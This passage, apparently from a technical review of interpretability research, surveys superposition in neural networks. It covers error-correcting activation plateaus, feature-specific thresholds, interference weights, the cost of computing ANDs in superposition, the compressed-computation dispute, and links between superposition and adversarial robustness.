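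Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Characterizing stable regions* that stable regions are much larger than the regions where the network is exactly linear, so a plateau does not correspond to the threshold of a single neuron either.

If a model corrected each feature separately, any sparse combination of features should have a plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing each active latent of a real activation with another that was about equally rare. The resulting vectors had weaker plateaus than real activations. Choosing replacements that also preserved each latent's cosine similarity to the strongest one reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Either SAE latents represent the model's features poorly, or the model corrects familiar combinations of features instead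 of each feature on its own.

More recent work also suggests that models correct whole activation vectors. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found that a model's layers stretch a region in the middle of the path between two real activations, which pushes the activations apart. Paths between synthetic vectors with similar statistics had no such region. When they inserted synthetic vectors into a model, the vectors' lengths at first changed abnormally from layer to layer but gradually began to grow at the usual rate. They interpret this as the model moving the vectors towards more natural activations. Such a process could remove interference, but it does not require a threshold for each feature.

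### A test for separate thresholds

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for thresholds on particular directions. They rotated an activation towards one direction, towards a second, and towards mixtures of the two. For each, they recorded how large the change could become before the activations in a late layer changed by a set amount. They scaled the results so that the limit for each pure direction was 1, and fitted the limits for mixtures with components a and b to the curve

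a^p + b^p = 1.

If the model responds only to the overall size of a change, p is 2 and mixtures have the same limit as pure directions. If each direction has its own independent threshold, p is infinite and a mixture can grow until one of its components reaches 1. The limit for an even mixture of two directions is 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which rises from 1 at p = 2 to 1.41 at infinite p.

The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B and the extra size that each average p implies for an even mixture. Contrastive directions are differences between average activations for matched sentences, such as sentences about "he" and "she". The MELBO method searches for directions with large effects on later layers.

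| Directions | Average p | 95% interval | Extra size of an even mixture at its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences between unrelated activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The most informative control uses differences between unrelated activations, because these match the contrastive directions in everything except the shared concept. Every direction in this comparison is at right angles to the original activation, which avoids the flaw in the 2024 experiment. The contrastive result held in five other models and when the researchers changed the layer, the text source and the response measure.

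The value of p also matters for superposition. With p = 2, the response depends on a matrix with at most m nonzero eigenvalues, so it cannot single out more than m directions. A higher p removes that limit, but it does not show that the model singles out more than m.

The effect is small, at most about 6 percent, whereas independent thresholds would let an even mixture grow 41 percent larger than a pure direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that their candidate directions match the true features only roughly. In a toy network that removes noise from more features than it has neurons, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The results for Gemma are therefore compatible with stronger filtering of the true features, but do not demonstrate it. Early attempts to find features by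 searching for directions with a high p also found directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Interference weights

Overlap affects connections between features as well as readings. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reinterpret the original toy model as a network that copies each feature. The matrix U = WᵀW gives the effective weight from every input feature to every output feature. Copying 100 features requires only the 100 weights on the diagonal, but with 20 dimensions the other 9,900 cannot all be zero. Olah, Turner and Conerly call these unwanted connections interference weights.

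Interference weights have two main definitions. One compares the observed weights with the ideal weights, roughly the weights the network would learn if it did not have to compress its features. The other sets a single weight to zero and measures the change in the loss. If the loss rises, the weight is real, and if the loss stays the same or falls, the weight is interference.

Size alone does not distinguish the two kinds of weight. In the pentagon, an active feature has a weight of −0.81 to each of two others, nearly as large in magnitude as its weight of 1 to itself. When only one feature is active, the ReLU sets the negative outputs these weights produce to zero. When two features joined by one of these weights are active together, the weights between them reduce both outputs, so removing those weights would lower the loss.

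Olah, Turner and Conerly also examine a language model, the one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues, looking at the weights that connect its SAE latents to the tokens it can predict. For a latent that responds to Hebrew, a histogram of these weights resembles the toy model's, in which many interference weights cluster around zero and real weights lie further out. They also compare two copies of a model trained from different random seeds. In the toy model, real weights are clearly positive in both copies, while interference weights in one copy are unrelated to those in the other. Plots for the transformer show much the same pattern. For a latent that responds to base64 text, real and apparent interference weights overlap in size, so discarding all the small weights would remove real connections too.

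This evidence consists of resemblances between plots, and the researchers ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting. Measuring interference weights directly in a large model would take a lot of computation, because two layers with a million features each have a trillion connections between them.

A ReLU cannot filter interference in the weights from latents to tokens, because the path from a latent to a token's score is linear apart from a normalisation step. False connections therefore reach the scores. Networks may limit the damage by placing interference where it rarely matters. In a toy model with two sets of features that never occur together, the weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. Those connections do no harm as long as features from the two sets never occur together.

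### Why computing costs more than storing

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. For example, it might compute the AND of two features, which is active only when both are. A simple way to do this is to add their readings, which gives about 2 if both features are active and about 1 if only one is. The gap between these cases is still 1, the same as between a present and an absent feature, but the sum contains the interference from both readings.

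Li and colleagues calculated the width at which thresholds get every such pair right. For random directions it is approximately

k (3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))².

With 50 of a million features active, computing the AND of every pair requires about 9,300 dimensions, compared with 3,200 for reading the features themselves. A layer with 4,096 dimensions could therefore support the readings but not all the ANDs. If the threshold is halfway between 1 and 2 instead of at its best position, the ANDs require about 13,000 dimensions. Both widths for the ANDs assume that every pair has its own output neuron, which would mean 500 billion neurons for a million features.

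A single neuron can help compute the AND of many pairs of features. In a construction by Hänni and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues describe, each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it responds only if at least two of its features are active. Averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both features in a pair approximates their AND. With 10,000 features and a million neurons, each connected to any given feature with a probability of 1 percent, about 100 neurons connect to each pair, and the million neurons are enough for all of the roughly 50 million pairs. If three features are active, the average output is about 1.01 for a pair with both members active and 0.02 for a pair with only one.

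The errors are small because few features are active, but they can build up over many layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate between layers that compute and layers that correct errors, and this is the theoretical reason to expect plateaus in trained models.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, remove the interference at each step of the computation. They compress n features, each 0 or 1, into about √n log n dimensions, using a random matrix of zeros and ones. Multiplying by a second matrix gives 1 for an active feature and a much smaller value for an inactive one, so a threshold at one half removes all the errors. They also prove that, for some families of tasks, no network can be much narrower. In one such family, the network must compute n ANDs and output them in a specified order. There are n! possible orders, so the weights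 must hold about n log n bits to specify one. A fixed number of m × m weight matrices, with a few bits per weight, holds only on the order of m² bits. The number of ANDs can therefore grow only about as fast as m²/log m, whereas the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with m.

This limit applies to a network design that must be able to perform every task in the family. A particular task may need less, and Hänni and colleagues' construction is narrower because it performs only one task, computing the AND of every pair.

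### The compressed-computation dispute

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Braun and colleagues (2025) seemed to have a trained example, a network with 50 neurons that had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. A network that computes 50 of these functions perfectly and none of the others has an average loss of 0.083 per feature. Their network had a lower loss, so it appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons.

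Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The original network stored its inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions and carried them past the neurons to the output, where each feature arrived mixed with small amounts of the others. If W_E is the matrix of those directions and x the list of inputs, the neurons had to produce

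ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_EᵀW_E.

The second term cancels the interference from the overlapping directions. Because it is linear, the network could lower its loss by approximating it without computing any extra ReLUs. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with the mixing term also returned to the loss of 0.083 as soon as they continued its training without that term. Increasing the size of M improved the loss up to a point. They could not fully explain the network, since weights derived from M alone beat the simple baseline but did not match the trained network.

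The loss function also mattered. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing term and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. With squared errors, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1. With fourth powers, it adds 100 times as much as they do, which heavily penalizes ignoring half the features. The network trained on squared errors learned half the functions and ignored the rest, while the one trained on fourth powers learned all 100 about equally well. Every other exponent they tried above 2, starting at 2.5, had the same effect.

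The second network gives each feature a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codes. A feature has weights of about 0.34 to the neurons in its code and about −0.02 to the others. When one positive feature is active, the small negative weights push the other neurons below zero, and the ReLU sets them to zero. To check that the codes identify the features, the researchers moved one feature's neuron activations onto another feature's code. The second feature then had the largest output in every case. A simplified network with the same codes but only three adjustable numbers had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained one, while ignoring half the features gives a loss 28 times as high.

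This network filters interference, but with the usual drawback that its outputs are systematically too small. This happens because shrinking the outputs also shrinks the false signals that reach the many inactive features. Shi and colleagues report an average slope of about 0.81, where 1 would be correct.

The result is good evidence that training can find shared codes for computation, but the setting is narrow. On average only two features are active at once, and each input arrives separately, so the network doesn't have to read features that are already in superposition. *Compressed Computation* (2025) distinguishes the problem of working with overlapping features, which it calls "computation in superposition", from the problem of having too few neurons, which it calls "compressed computation". A language model would face both problems, and its training uses neither of these two losses.

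### When filtering fails

A threshold that filters out typical interference can fail in the worst case, when all the contributions have the same sign. If 1,000 features each change by only 0.05, and each has an overlap of 1/64 with the feature being read, that reading can change by 0.78, enough to cross a threshold of one half. This may be how adversarial examples work, which are inputs with changes too small for people to notice that cause a network to make mistakes.

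Stevinson and colleagues make this argument in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They also found that correlated inputs lead separately trained models to arrange their directions similarly, which would help explain why one altered input can fool several models. Gorton and Lewis (2025) also link adversarial examples to superposition, and they found that adversarial training, which includes altered inputs in the training data, reduces superposition.

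In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) looked for an explanation in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Adversarially trained models represented fewer features than ordinary ones. In a further test, 30 features had values up to 6 and the other 70 had values up to 0.2. Adversarial training made the models drop exactly the 70 weak features, even at sparsity levels where ordinary training kept all of them.

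That test is weak evidence about superposition, because the permitted changes to the input were a tenth of its average length. When a fifth of the features are active, changes of that size are about 1.3, or seven times the typical value of an active weak feature. Features that such changes can swamp are of little use to a model, whether or not their directions overlap. Elimadi also chose the range of sparsity levels because the effect appears there.

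Other measurements conflict with the idea that robust networks have less superposition. Bereska and colleagues used their entropy-based feature count and found that adversarial training can increase the number of effective features while making a network more robust. Whether the count rose or fell depended on the task's difficulty and the network's capacity.
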